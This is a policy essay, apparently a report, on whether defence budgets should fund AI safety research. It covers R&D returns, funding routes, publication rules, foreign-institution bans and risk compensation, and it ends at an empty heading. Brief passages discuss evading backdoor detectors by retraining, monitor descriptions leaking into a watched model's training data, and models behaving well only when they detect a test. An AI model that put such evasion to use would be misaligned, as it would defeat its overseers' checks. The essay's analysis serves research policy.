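Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American agencies: the defence and energy departments, NASA, NSF and the National Institutes of Health. Governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well, which would make a simple comparison of research spending with growth misleading. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore looked into why each budget changed and concentrated on changes that were largely unexpected and had no other obvious link to innovation. They then tracked business productivity, meaning how much firms produce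 from given amounts of labour and capital, for up to 15 years.

Civilian research raised productivity, though the effect became clear only after about eight years. Part of the gain came indirectly, because state and local governments also built more schools, roads and power systems. With that part removed, a 1% increase in the stock of civilian research raises output by about 0.06%. The stock averaged 3.9% of GDP over the period, so an extra dollar of it adds roughly

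0.06 ÷ 0.039 = $1.54

to output each year. Fieldhouse and Mertens's own estimates run from $1.40 to $2.10, or a yearly return of 140–210%, which suggests that the government spends far too little on civilian research.

They found little sign that defence research had a lasting effect on productivity. But their estimates varied so much between versions of the calculation that they call the results inconclusive, which is not the same as finding a return of zero. The military often keeps its research secret, so other people can't build on it. Increases in defence budgets also mostly paid companies to develop and improve products, while increases in civilian budgets paid for more basic research and lasting growth in work at universities and government agencies. The benefits of defence research may also take more than 15 years to appear.

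A published university study under a 6.1 grant looks much more like the civilian spending in these data than the defence spending, so the result is weak evidence against the proposal. It is stronger evidence against the idea that AI safety would benefit from a general increase in defence research spending, most of which would go to companies developing products.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, asked what companies do with their own research money when the government spends more on research. They compared industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and followed individual firms in France. Governments may favour industries already doing well, so the researchers used changes in defence research spending that they could predict from national military spending. The increases after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance,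 had nothing to do with which industries had promising technology.

Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own by another 5–6%, so public money did not replace private money. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, puts the effect of defence research alone at 4.3%. Productivity also rose, and companies in the same industry abroad did more research.

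The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fieldhouse and Mertens also saw private research rise after defence budgets grew, but the increase later reversed. Moretti and colleagues' result eases the worry that AI companies would respond to public funding by cutting their own safety work. But if public funding does lead to more private research in the AI industry, a worrying amount of it would probably go towards making models more powerful.

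### How tightly to specify the research

Whoever pays, officials have to decide how much to tell applicants about the research they want to fund. The US Air Force has tried two approaches with small companies. In its conventional competitions, officials describe a technology and companies bid to develop it. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company could propose anything that might be useful.

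Howell and colleagues compared the two kinds using 7,300 proposals from 3,200 companies between 2017 and 2019. Within each kind, they compared companies that scored just high enough to win with companies that just missed, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

| Outcome | Effect of winning an open competition | Effect of winning a conventional competition |
|---|---|---|
| Later venture capital investment | 5.4 percentage points likelier, against an average of about 8% | No significant effect |
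| Later defence contract outside the scheme | 7.5 points likelier, against an average of about 15% | No effect |
| Patents | Likelier, and more original | No significant effect |
| Another award from the same scheme | No effect | Likelier |
| Estimated net benefit of one more competition | About $1 million | About $1,000 |

Winning a conventional competition mainly improved a company's chance of winning the next one. Some companies had relied on these awards for years while producing little that the Air Force used.

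Companies in the open competitions were about half as old and half as large as those in conventional ones, so the results might reflect who applied rather than the freedom they had. To check this, Howell and colleagues looked at other Air Force reforms that had attracted similar start-ups but kept specific topics, and found smaller effects. They also found that conventional competitions with vaguer topics did more for innovation than those with more specific ones. They kept their main conclusion in the version that a leading economics journal accepted in 2025.

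The measures suit start-ups better than safety researchers. Investors may back an AI company because its product is powerful, regardless of its effect on safety. One of the four researchers also worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success. Still, open competitions seem to work because officials don't know what is possible, which is at least as true of alignment as of aircraft software. AICRAFT, which asked researchers for their own risky ideas, resembles an open competition. AI Forge's first 15 research challenges resemble the conventional approach, but DARPA could reserve part of AI Forge's budget for proposals that match none of them.

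### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* barred the US defence department from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule is now known as the Mansfield Amendment. Harvard had $4.2 million in defence contracts at the time. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) said that the rule could end most of the department's grants there, but probably would not.

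According to Physics Today, the department told its research offices to record each project's purpose and its connection to a military function, and to end any project without such a connection. John Foster, the department's head of research, argued in a long letter to Mansfield that no research effort stays healthy for long without some basic research. Mansfield then asked GAO to check how the department was applying the rule. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that officials had disqualified some projects but had not decided what to do with the equipment. The Navy and the Air Force planned to leave it where it was until someone needed it.

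Congress soon loosened the test. Its 1970 law let the department fund research, including projects that contractors had chosen themselves, if the secretary of defence saw "a potential relationship" to a military function. But officials had learned to be careful. In 1972 DARPA transferred its university materials science laboratories to NSF. It had funded open-ended AI research at places like MIT and Stanford, but during the 1970s it increasingly asked for results that the armed forces could use.

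Some AI safety research would pass even the 1969 test. For example, a ministry that gives soldiers a chatbot has a direct interest in research on stopping enemies from tricking the chatbot. A study of whether models hide their intentions has a potential relationship to military functions, since armies use the same models as everyone else, but a strict official might not find the relationship "direct and apparent". The most general research, which may be the most valuable to civilians, is therefore the most likely to lose its funding if Congress tightens the rule again. NSF took over some of the abandoned work in the 1970s, but it could hardly do so again on the $4.0 billion budget the president has requested.

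### Cancer research in the defence budget

The closest precedent for the proposal is defence funding of medical research. In 1992, after a campaign by breast cancer patients, Congress put $210 million for such research into the defence budget, according to the news site ArcaMax. The Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs now cover many diseases, and in recent years have received about $1 billion a year.

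The Pentagon has never asked for this medical research money. Congress adds it to the defence budget each year and names the diseases, and an Army medical command runs the competitions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs* explains. Researchers outside the department can apply. Outside scientists and patients score the applications, and a second panel then weighs the best ones against the programme's aims. A defence department can therefore run something close to civilian peer review if Congress wants it to. The programme's website, CDMRP, says its funds do not count as part of the department's core mission.

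Critics have used the logic of that admission for years. *Department of Everything* (2012), by the Republican senator Tom Coburn, argued that the programme duplicated other federal agencies' work and that lobbyists were using the defence budget as a Trojan horse. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, said that cancer research might be worthwhile but that the defence budget should not pay for it. It complained that Congress had added far more for civilian cancer research than for brain injuries and post-traumatic stress, which soldiers suffer in large numbers. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Meddling in medical research and development* conceded that the sums were small compared with the rest of the Pentagon budget, but argued that medical experts should decide how to spend them.

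Senator John McCain tried to restrict the programme to research with a military purpose, but the Senate voted the plan down in 2016, according to Stars and Stripes' *Senate rejects restrictions on $1 billion in DOD medical research*. The complaint about duplication has also weakened. Roll Call's *Fears grow about plan to cut Pentagon medical research fund* (2025) reports that GAO reviewed the programme in 2022 and assessed its management favourably, including its coordination with civilian agencies.

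McCain objected to the programme's purpose, however, and good management does not resolve that objection. The programme has survived for more than 30 years because patients and their families in every state ask their senators to protect it. Even so, Congress cut its budget by more than half for 2025. In May 2026 the Defense Health Research Consortium (2026), a group of the programme's supporters, again wrote to the Senate to ask for money.

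AI safety research has a better claim on the defence budget than breast cancer research does, because the armed forces use AI systems that enemies can attack. But no comparable group of voters supports it, and researchers cannot plan a five-year project with confidence if their funding depends on whether Congress chooses to renew it each year.

### The American centre and the British institute

The case for civilian funders also depends on the budgets of the existing ones. In the United States, the obvious candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is a quarter of the $40 million announced for AI Forge. A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte,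 thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

The centre's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House removed the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns as director after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department put Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent organisation, in temporary charge. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* gives no reason for Fall's departure. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models.

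The centre has also moved closer to the president. In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to the president's science adviser and cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who say the centre's leaders have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will soften findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being nearer to the president might bring the centre influence and money, which is possible, since it had little of either before. Transformer found that the centre's tests had hardly affected the government's decisions that year to restrict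 some models and delay others.

Britain's AI Security Institute has much more money than the American centre. Its budget is about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and the October 2026 budget promised it another £120 million. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at an eighth of the institute's. Transformer puts it at just over a sixth, because it includes a loan that raises the American figure to about $15 million this year. The institute also has more than three times as many staff. In the safety documents they published for their models in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses that the institute had found and none that the American centre had found.

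The institute is not independent of politicians either. It is part of the science ministry, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors wrote a public letter to the prime minister at the end of November. Its connection to the head of government is quite open, and it has continued to publish, including an account of how agents misbehaved in its own tests. Publication gives outsiders a way to notice if ministers interfere.

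*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The institute cannot compel companies to show it new models, so it depends on their goodwill. If Parliament gave it that power, companies might share less voluntarily, but without it the institute has a reason to avoid offending them. Defence money would not solve this problem, though a larger budget for outside research would support more people who do not depend on the companies' goodwill.

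The security establishment also influences civilian AI policy without paying for it. The president's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that such appointments present AI safety as a security matter that needs secrecy, to the detriment of consumers, privacy and civil rights.

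### The Pentagon's own record

A department that neglects the safety of its own AI might be a poor choice to fund other people's AI safety research. In October 2026, GAO reported several reasons for concern about the Pentagon, including that most of the posts in its responsible AI office were empty.

The Pentagon has a council where its branches are meant to share advice on responsible AI. Military Times reports that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the staff who organise it were busy with other work. Officials from four branches said they had run into problems during the gap that the council might have helped solve. When it started meeting again, it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, so the US Government Accountability Office thought it could stop meeting again.

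The department sets out its expectations in six principles, which cover areas such as oversight, testing and monitoring. The principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that they do not have the force of a department instruction. Most of the ten projects GAO surveyed had taken at least first steps to follow them, but four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles.

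The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October. Its officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. GAO also asked Congress to make the department act on older recommendations, including one to identify its AI staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Across its whole civilian workforce, the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 jobs in 2025, a tenth of the total, without a plan to assess the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

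The report shows that the department struggles to use safety knowledge it already has, but DARPA might still run a research programme well. It recruits its own managers, and it supported useful work on robustness long before the present leadership arrived. However, if a university team invented a better way to monitor AI agents, an office with three staff could do little to spread it among more than 300 military projects. A ministry that funds research should therefore also pay for people who can apply the results, or the work will benefit civilians but not its own soldiers.

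### Comparing the routes

A defence ministry can fund the research through its own laboratories, direct grants, a joint programme or a transfer to a civilian institute. The choice depends partly on additionality, the share of funded work that would not have happened otherwise. If a ministry spends $40 million and a civilian agency responds by cutting its own AI safety grants by $30 million, only $10 million of the research is additional.

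| Route | Additionality | Expertise | Independence from the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grants | Fairly high, if civilian funders do not withdraw | Strong on attacks and hostile states; depends heavily on individual managers | Low: officials choose the questions and the winners |
| Joint programme | Fairly high, if the partner adds new money | Broadest, since each side can cover the other's gaps | Depends on who has the final vote |
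| Transfer to a civilian institute | At risk if the finance ministry cuts the institute's usual budget | Strong in Britain; the American centre is capable but very small | Highest, though ministers still control the institute |
| The ministry's own laboratories | Uncertain, since they can relabel existing work | Strong on military systems and secret material | None |

For Britain, a transfer looks best. The institute has already reviewed more good proposals than it could afford, and funding the 41 that its Alignment Project shortlisted and then rejected would cost only about £18 million. Most of the money would go to work that has no funder, unless some of those teams have since found one. However, the Treasury might use the transfer as a reason to cut the institute's ordinary budget. If the defence ministry gave £30 million and the Treasury cut the same amount, the country would have no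 more research than before, and the institute would depend on the defence ministry for almost half of its £66 million. Parliament could guard against this by setting a minimum for the institute's ordinary budget before the transfer begins.

The same route is much less attractive in the United States. A transfer of $100 million would be ten times the centre's annual budget, and the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its assessments. Defence officials would no longer choose the projects, but the White House might. The centre's staff are skilled (its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI), but they cannot make up for a ban on publishing.

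A joint programme with NSF is the better American option, because NSF has experienced reviewers and long relationships with universities. AI Forge has the right partners, but most of its government sponsors are defence or intelligence bodies. If NSF's reviewers decided who received at least half the money, and applicants could propose their own questions, the programme would combine the defence budget with most of the advantages of civilian science. NSF's contribution would also have to be new money, since moving it from other AI safety projects would add nothing to the field's total funding.

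Direct grants make most sense for research on how hostile states might attack AI systems, because defence officials know things about this that civilian reviewers do not. Direct grants are also the quickest to arrange, so they may be the only realistic choice if the NSF loses half its budget. The ministry's own laboratories should get money for secret work and weapons testing, but a minister who wants universities and companies to use the results would do better to fund outside researchers.

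## What defence funding does to openness and research agendas

Outside researchers who accept a defence ministry's money agree to follow its rules, which in the United States affect what they can publish and whom they can work with. Critics say the money also changes which questions they study.

### What researchers may publish

The Pentagon's promise not to restrict fundamental research dates from a 1985 government directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning from American laboratories, but they chose to rely on classification. In 2010 Ashton Carter, a senior Pentagon official, told programme managers to keep unclassified awards free of export controls, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

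Officials can still restrict research by classifying a topic before they fund it, or by paying for the work under a category that the promise does not cover. A new law, regulation or executive order can override the promise. A team that needs access to secret data or a military model may have to sign an agreement limiting what it can report.

The government can also restrict research without classifying it, by labelling it "controlled unclassified information". Only officials with special authority can classify a study, but many more people can apply this label. The National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023) cites a report that urged NSF to discourage such intermediate restrictions on fundamental research, and suggests that the same advice might apply to basic research funded by the Pentagon.

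Universities can refuse restrictive terms, though this would be expensive for some. Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the defence department (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024, *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*). Its default policy is that researchers must be free to publish. It sends restricted work to separate, semi-autonomous units, but allows exceptions in its academic departments.

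DARPA's older programmes on explanation and robustness tested the promise that researchers would be free to publish, and they produced public papers and tools. An open-source requirement goes further, because a team that is free to publish a paper can still withhold its code. GARD's researchers released their code, but AI Forge's licence rule and CLARA's similar one are too new to judge.

Civilian funders' rules can also make open publication harder. In 2026 NSF drafted grant rules that would require immediate free access to papers but stop researchers from spending grant money on publication costs, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*. This would matter less in AI than in most sciences, because AI researchers usually post their papers online for free.

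### What secrecy costs, and what publication costs

Publication matters more for safety research than for most defence research, because other developers' mistakes can harm the ministry's own country. Suppose ten companies each have a 0.1% chance a year of disastrously losing control of a model, so that the total risk is about 1%. A new method halves the risk for any company that uses it. If all ten use it, the total falls to about 0.5%. If the ministry shares it only with its own supplier, the total falls to about 0.95%, a tenth of the reduction.

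Publishing a weakness can also help attackers. Suppose a team discovers an internal signal that reveals a hidden backdoor in a model. Once the team publishes, an attacker can keep training a sabotaged model until the signal vanishes, which makes the detector useless. A human attacker may not even be necessary, because AI models learn from public text, and a detailed description of a monitor may end up in the training data of the model it is supposed to watch.

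Computer security researchers have long told a product's maker about a flaw first and published once there is a fix. AI researchers sometimes do the same. *AI Safety in China #26* describes work on OpenClaw, an AI agent, in which researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Nanjing University and a Chinese government academy published a vulnerability together with a patch.

Delaying publication works well when developers can repair the fault, but jailbreaks have been hard to eliminate, as the 60,000 successful exploits in one competition suggest. A ministry may therefore have good reason to withhold a particular attack for longer than a few weeks. It has much less reason to withhold the general finding that a type of safeguard fails, since other developers may be relying on that safeguard and attackers may discover the fault for themselves.

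### Who may take part

In a May 2025 report, since declassified, the Pentagon's inspector general found that two people were too few to check more than 27,000 academic research awards for foreign influence. Military Times reports that about 80% of the Air Force transactions inspectors sampled lacked documents that could reveal a problem. Neither the Air Force nor DARPA had done the required yearly check for researchers in banned foreign recruitment schemes.

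In January 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, ordered tighter screening. Officials must now make annual spot checks of all fundamental research awards that carry security conditions and at least a quarter of the rest, according to AIP's *The Week of Jan. 12*. Michael also told the department to find software that could vet researchers automatically and keep monitoring them.

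Two people can't do this work by hand, but automated screening can produce mostly false warnings when real offenders are rare. If 1% of the 27,000 awards involved a hidden tie that matters, a program that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would produce about 240 correct warnings and 1,340 false ones. If each warning took a day to investigate, two people would need more than three years to get through them.

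Mistakes about who funded a paper have already happened. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party used AI tools for a report alleging that the Pentagon had helped pay for 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. The committee says more than 700 of them had partners connected to China's defence research and industry. But according to Military Times, the report named a Chinese laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when the laboratory had supported only one, and listed a paper as Pentagon-funded when it had only cited Pentagon-funded work.

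The China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage during Donald Trump's first term, involved similar errors. About 30% of its 77 cases concerned academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding. Often the rules had not required disclosure, or the alleged partners and funding did not exist.

### The list of foreign institutions

Defence money cannot be used for fundamental research with foreign institutions on the Section 1286 list, or with anyone who works at one. The July 2026 version names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, including three newly added leading civilian universities, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong.

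The case for listing them is serious. Kharon, a security-risk research firm, found that a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong had worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles, while the university maintained research ties with American institutions. At least five of the university's schools hold licences for military-quality work. But the laboratory belongs to the school of materials science, and the ban also covers researchers at the university who study the safety of AI agents.

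The department's guide for reviewers, Department of War (2026), adds twelve other government lists and explains how to treat past contacts. Reviewers look back five years and apply today's list. An American professor who wrote a journal article with a Fudan colleague in 2023 and now wants a defence grant would therefore need a plan to reduce the risk, even though Fudan was not on the list in 2023. Reviewers may not reject the proposal for co-authorship alone, but the ban would apply if the Fudan colleague joined the new project. The checks cover only the key people on a project, and having studied at a listed university does not count as an affiliation.

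Universities have gone further than the list requires. On 17 August 2026 the department gave 30 of them, including MIT, Harvard and Berkeley, two weeks to audit their foreign ties. The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). In October the department reported that the audits had led to more than 80 terminations or similar steps, some of them precautions against organisations not on the list. *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'* (Harper, 2026) found no sign that any of the 30 would lose money. But Michael said that universities with poor security were "on notice" and suggested more audits might follow.

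### What this costs AI safety

AI research depends heavily on people who move between countries, and fewer researchers now leave China. Among researchers who had studied in China and published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, about 30% were still in China in 2019 and 68% in 2025. Those already in America have mostly stayed. Of about 100 scholars of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87% were still in the country six years later. American universities can therefore rely less than before on Chinese researchers coming to them. These figures are not evidence that screening drives people away, because most of the shift towards staying in China came before the 2026 rules, and better jobs there may explain much of it.

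China also has safety researchers. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, many of them from 11 research groups. Some of these researchers may understand Chinese models better than any American team does, so both countries would learn more if their researchers could compare tests and repeat each other's experiments.

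Cooperation also has risks, since a shared test may reveal what a model can do or how a government protects it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares these risks in four areas of safety research and argues that governments should weigh them area by area. It leaves the benefits to later work, so it does not show how much cooperation would be worth the risk. Still, a rule based on a colleague's employer treats joint work on a harmless benchmark the same as joint work on a cyber weapon.

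The present ban leaves some room for work with Chinese researchers. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes a security policy centre at Tsinghua University, but not Tsinghua as a whole or Peking University. Chinese researchers can also read and use whatever Americans publish. The department can waive the ban for a particular grant if doing so serves national security, and a waiver for a joint study of how to keep AI agents under control arguably would. No waiver for AI safety work seems to be public, so it would be unwise to count on one.

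In a joint programme, NSF could pay for the parts that involve researchers at listed institutions, since the ban applies to defence money. That too is untested and may not remain possible. NSF's draft rules contain new security provisions, according to AIP's *The Week of June 29, 2026* (2026). A proposal in Congress, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would forbid research collaboration under any federal award with institutions on government restricted lists. If it became law, American researchers would gain much less freedom by choosing a civilian funder. A British or Japanese funder could still support the work.

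### Which questions researchers ask

A funder's influence on what people study is harder to see than publication and security rules, which are written down. Widder and colleagues looked for this influence in the Pentagon's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. They downloaded 46,175 documents from the government's grants website, of which 9,292 came from the Pentagon, and kept the 7,187 Pentagon documents in PDF format.

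They made these searchable and grouped calls with almost identical titles to follow a programme from year to year. They also used a topic model, a statistical tool that sorts text into themes by which words appear together. They used the software mainly to decide what to read closely, and chose three long-running series of basic research calls and a selection of DARPA calls about AI on the battlefield.

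One study found that calls for basic research often pointed towards military uses. A 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, used bold type to request "blue sky" research, but listed the programme's aims as new military capabilities and students trained for the defence workforce. Another basic research call invited work on an "Internet of Battlefield Things". A professor reading such a call could reasonably conclude that a military example would improve the application.

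Widder and colleagues also identified a "one small problem" caveat, in which officials praise a method, admit that it fails in realistic conditions, and offer money to fix the failure. In one 2021 funding call, officials praised the success of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at chess and Go but doubted whether it would work on practical problems. Widder and colleagues see this pattern as a way to justify continued spending on military AI. But much of robustness research also involves finding out why methods fail outside the laboratory, so the pattern alone does not show that a project serves military ends.

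The funding calls changed most sharply on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. In 2017 and 2018 officials complained of its "crippling fragility", and several calls forbade applicants to use it. By about 2020 officials were treating its spread as inevitable, although they still listed its faults. A team that depended on the earlier calls would have had to work on something else when deep learning already dominated AI research. Officials were right that deep learning was fragile, but they excluded it instead of funding research on its fragility.

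This is good evidence of what the department asked for, but much weaker evidence of what researchers did, because Widder and colleagues did not examine the winning proposals or the papers that followed. They describe their analysis as indicative, and because they selected the passages by judgement, readers cannot use them to estimate what share of calls pushed applicants towards weapons. They also did not compare these calls with civilian ones, which steer applicants too. NSF, for example, asks how a project will benefit society.

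A professor who wants to study how language models represent false statements could respond to a defence funding call by adding a paragraph about intelligence reports to her proposal and running the experiment she had already planned. She could also run it on military reports instead of news articles, which would probably change little. Or she could drop the question and study how to identify ships. The same call could lead to any of these responses, but only the last would be a real loss to civilian safety research.

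Someone could test whether defence funding changes what researchers study by comparing those who narrowly won a defence grant with those who narrowly missed one, as Howell and colleagues did with Air Force suppliers. If the two groups had similar interests beforehand and the winners later published more on military subjects, the funding probably caused the difference. Applicants who narrowly missed Alignment Project funding would offer a civilian comparison.

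There is some evidence that defence funders can change a field. Widder and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the Pentagon altered the course of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, when it moved from patient funding to judging projects by benchmark scores. That change affected how researchers measured progress, whatever their subject. Researchers also seem to have influenced the Pentagon, since new methods tended to appear in its calls for proposals shortly after they became fashionable in universities.

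Basic research status gives little protection here, because the calls that Widder and colleagues criticise most were for basic research. Sharing control with a civilian agency should help more, but it is no guarantee. In 2019, DARPA and NSF issued a joint call for hardware that lets AI systems learn from new data as it arrives, and this is one of the calls that Widder and colleagues connect with battlefield use. But the hardware would also be useful in a phone or a factory, and a single call is not a fair test of joint programmes. The most promising safeguard is to let applicants propose their own questions. This worked for the Air Force, though with start-ups rather than safety researchers.

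### Does military AI threaten openness in general?

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that turning a civilian discovery into a weapon takes much less work in AI than in most fields, so almost any advance may have military value. This gives governments a reason to control publications, researchers' travel and the sale of AI services. They already restrict exports of AI chips, and if they are unsure how much an advance matters, they may restrict it as a precaution.

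Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that a university laboratory that comes to depend on defence money might accept limits on whom it hires and what it publishes. Civilian computers and models that help an army could also become lawful targets in a war, because the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects civilian property only while it makes no effective contribution to military action. The researchers want universities to disclose military funding, keep military and civilian projects apart, and let students choose whether to do classified work.

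The argument is plausible, but it is a statement of position with no measurement of how much openness universities have lost. Most of it would still be true if defence ministries funded no safety research. Governments restrict AI because it is militarily useful, and universities could not change that by turning down grants. Turning them down would protect a university only from depending on the money, and capping the defence share of a department's budget could do much the same.

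Some universities have tried to refuse military work. Dozens in Germany have "civil clauses", which commit them to research for peaceful purposes. Bremen adopted one of the first in 1986. Many of the clauses do not define military research or penalise it, so it is hard to tell how many projects they have stopped. They are also hard to apply to dual-use work, and they have lost political support. North Rhine-Westphalia stopped requiring them in 2019, and Bavaria banned them in 2024.

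Japan's restraint had a clearer effect. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 and 1967 that they would not do military research. In 2017 it reaffirmed those statements and criticised the defence ministry's new grants for universities. University applications had already dropped sharply after the grants' first year. They stayed low for several years but have since risen above their original level.

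Part of the council's complaint in 2017 was that the ministry's own staff, rather than outside experts, would monitor the progress of the research, which the council regarded as excessive government interference. A ministry could meet that objection by paying for the research and letting a science agency supervise it.

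## Whether the research would mainly serve the military

Even researchers who publish freely and choose their own questions might help armies more than anyone else. Some opponents of defence funding therefore object to the research itself, however well the ministry treats the people who do it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Armed forces use AI less than they would like because it is unreliable.
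2. Safety research makes AI more reliable.
3. The world becomes more dangerous when armed forces use AI more.
4. Paying for safety research from the defence budget therefore does more harm than good.

### Does unreliability hold armies back?

The clearest evidence for the first step comes from the AI company Anthropic, which in February 2026 refused to let the US defence department use its models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said that today's best models were not reliable enough to power them. If researchers made the models reliable enough, Anthropic would lose one of its reasons for refusing.

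The department's behaviour suggests that unreliability does little to deter it from using AI. According to Amodei, Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but the department did not accept. It insisted on terms that allowed "any lawful use" and threatened to remove the company from its systems. Amodei was a party to the dispute, but his account fits the orders that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave in January. Hegseth's memo, Department of War (2026), lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. Officials must also measure how quickly they deploy AI, and base future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. In a speech that month, which Air University reported, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

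A critic writing in Inkstick concludes that the department measures success by speed of adoption, not reliability. That is slightly unfair, since a system that kept failing should score badly for its effect on missions. But commanders aren't waiting for reliable models; they have already used Claude to help rank targets in Iran. The first step is therefore mostly false for the Pentagon's current uses of AI, though it is more plausible for fully autonomous weapons, and perhaps for armed forces that take testing more seriously.

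### Does safety research make AI more usable?

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) explains how safety research can make models more capable by accident. Researchers usually try to raise some measure of safety, which they can do by improving only the model's safety or by making the model better at everything. Truthfulness, for example, depends on both honesty and accuracy, and any developer wants accuracy. The paper recommends that researchers report gains in general ability alongside gains in safety, and prefer methods that improve safety alone.

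That would not fully answer the worry about armies. Suppose a model used for intelligence analysis answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and states them all with equal confidence. Researchers then train it to mark 15 of its 20 wrong answers as doubtful, and none of the right ones. The model is no better at finding answers, but it would be much more useful to an army because an analyst could expect an unmarked answer to be right 94% of the time, up from 80% before the training.

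Research that finds faults can instead discourage military use. If evaluators show that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a commander has a reason not to use it. The second step is therefore true of most work on robustness and control, but less true of evaluation and of interpretability research that exposes deception.

An army can read a published paper whether the Pentagon or a science agency funded it, so the objection that the military could use the research counts against nearly all published safety research. Defence funding makes a difference only if it pays for work that nobody else would have funded, or steers researchers towards military problems.

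### Would wider use be more dangerous?

A more reliable system fails less often, but people may use it more, and for more serious decisions. The expected harm from its errors is

number of uses × chance of an error × harm from each error

The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Uses a year | Chance of a serious error | Deaths per error | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
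| More reliable, used as before | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.2 |
| More reliable, used five times as often | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, but for graver decisions | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 4 |

In the last case the system is ten times as reliable and kills twice as many people by mistake.

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to better safety by taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, has built an interactive version of a mathematical model by Robert Trager and colleagues that applies the idea to AI. In the model, developers can give up some safety for better performance. A safety breakthrough lets them build a more powerful system at the same risk, and competition pushes them to do so. This can cancel the whole safety benefit. Total risk can rise above its original level, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group thinks are very unlikely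 to apply in practice.

The model also implies that safety research helps most when developers are already reckless. These developers have pushed performance about as far as they can, so they can't use the extra safety to push it much further. A department that wants every new AI model within 30 days of its release seems closer to reckless than cautious. If so, Hegseth's haste makes safety research more valuable. But the model describes companies that build AI, and a defence department could still respond to more reliable AI by trusting it with more serious decisions.

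These calculations cover only mistakes, and many critics are at least as worried about what armies do on purpose. In *Collateral Damage*, an article for the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, Matthew Croft warns that language models produce false information, which could lead soldiers to attack the wrong target or start a conflict by accident. Croft also fears that Britain's planned £1 billion "digital targeting web" will leave soldiers minutes or even seconds to decide whether to kill. Safety research could reduce the first danger but not the second, which it might worsen by making soldiers trust the machine more. In an unjust war, even a perfectly reliable weapon kills people who should not have died. Whether more effective armed forces make the world safer depends on which governments control them and how those governments use them.

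### Does the harm outweigh the benefit?

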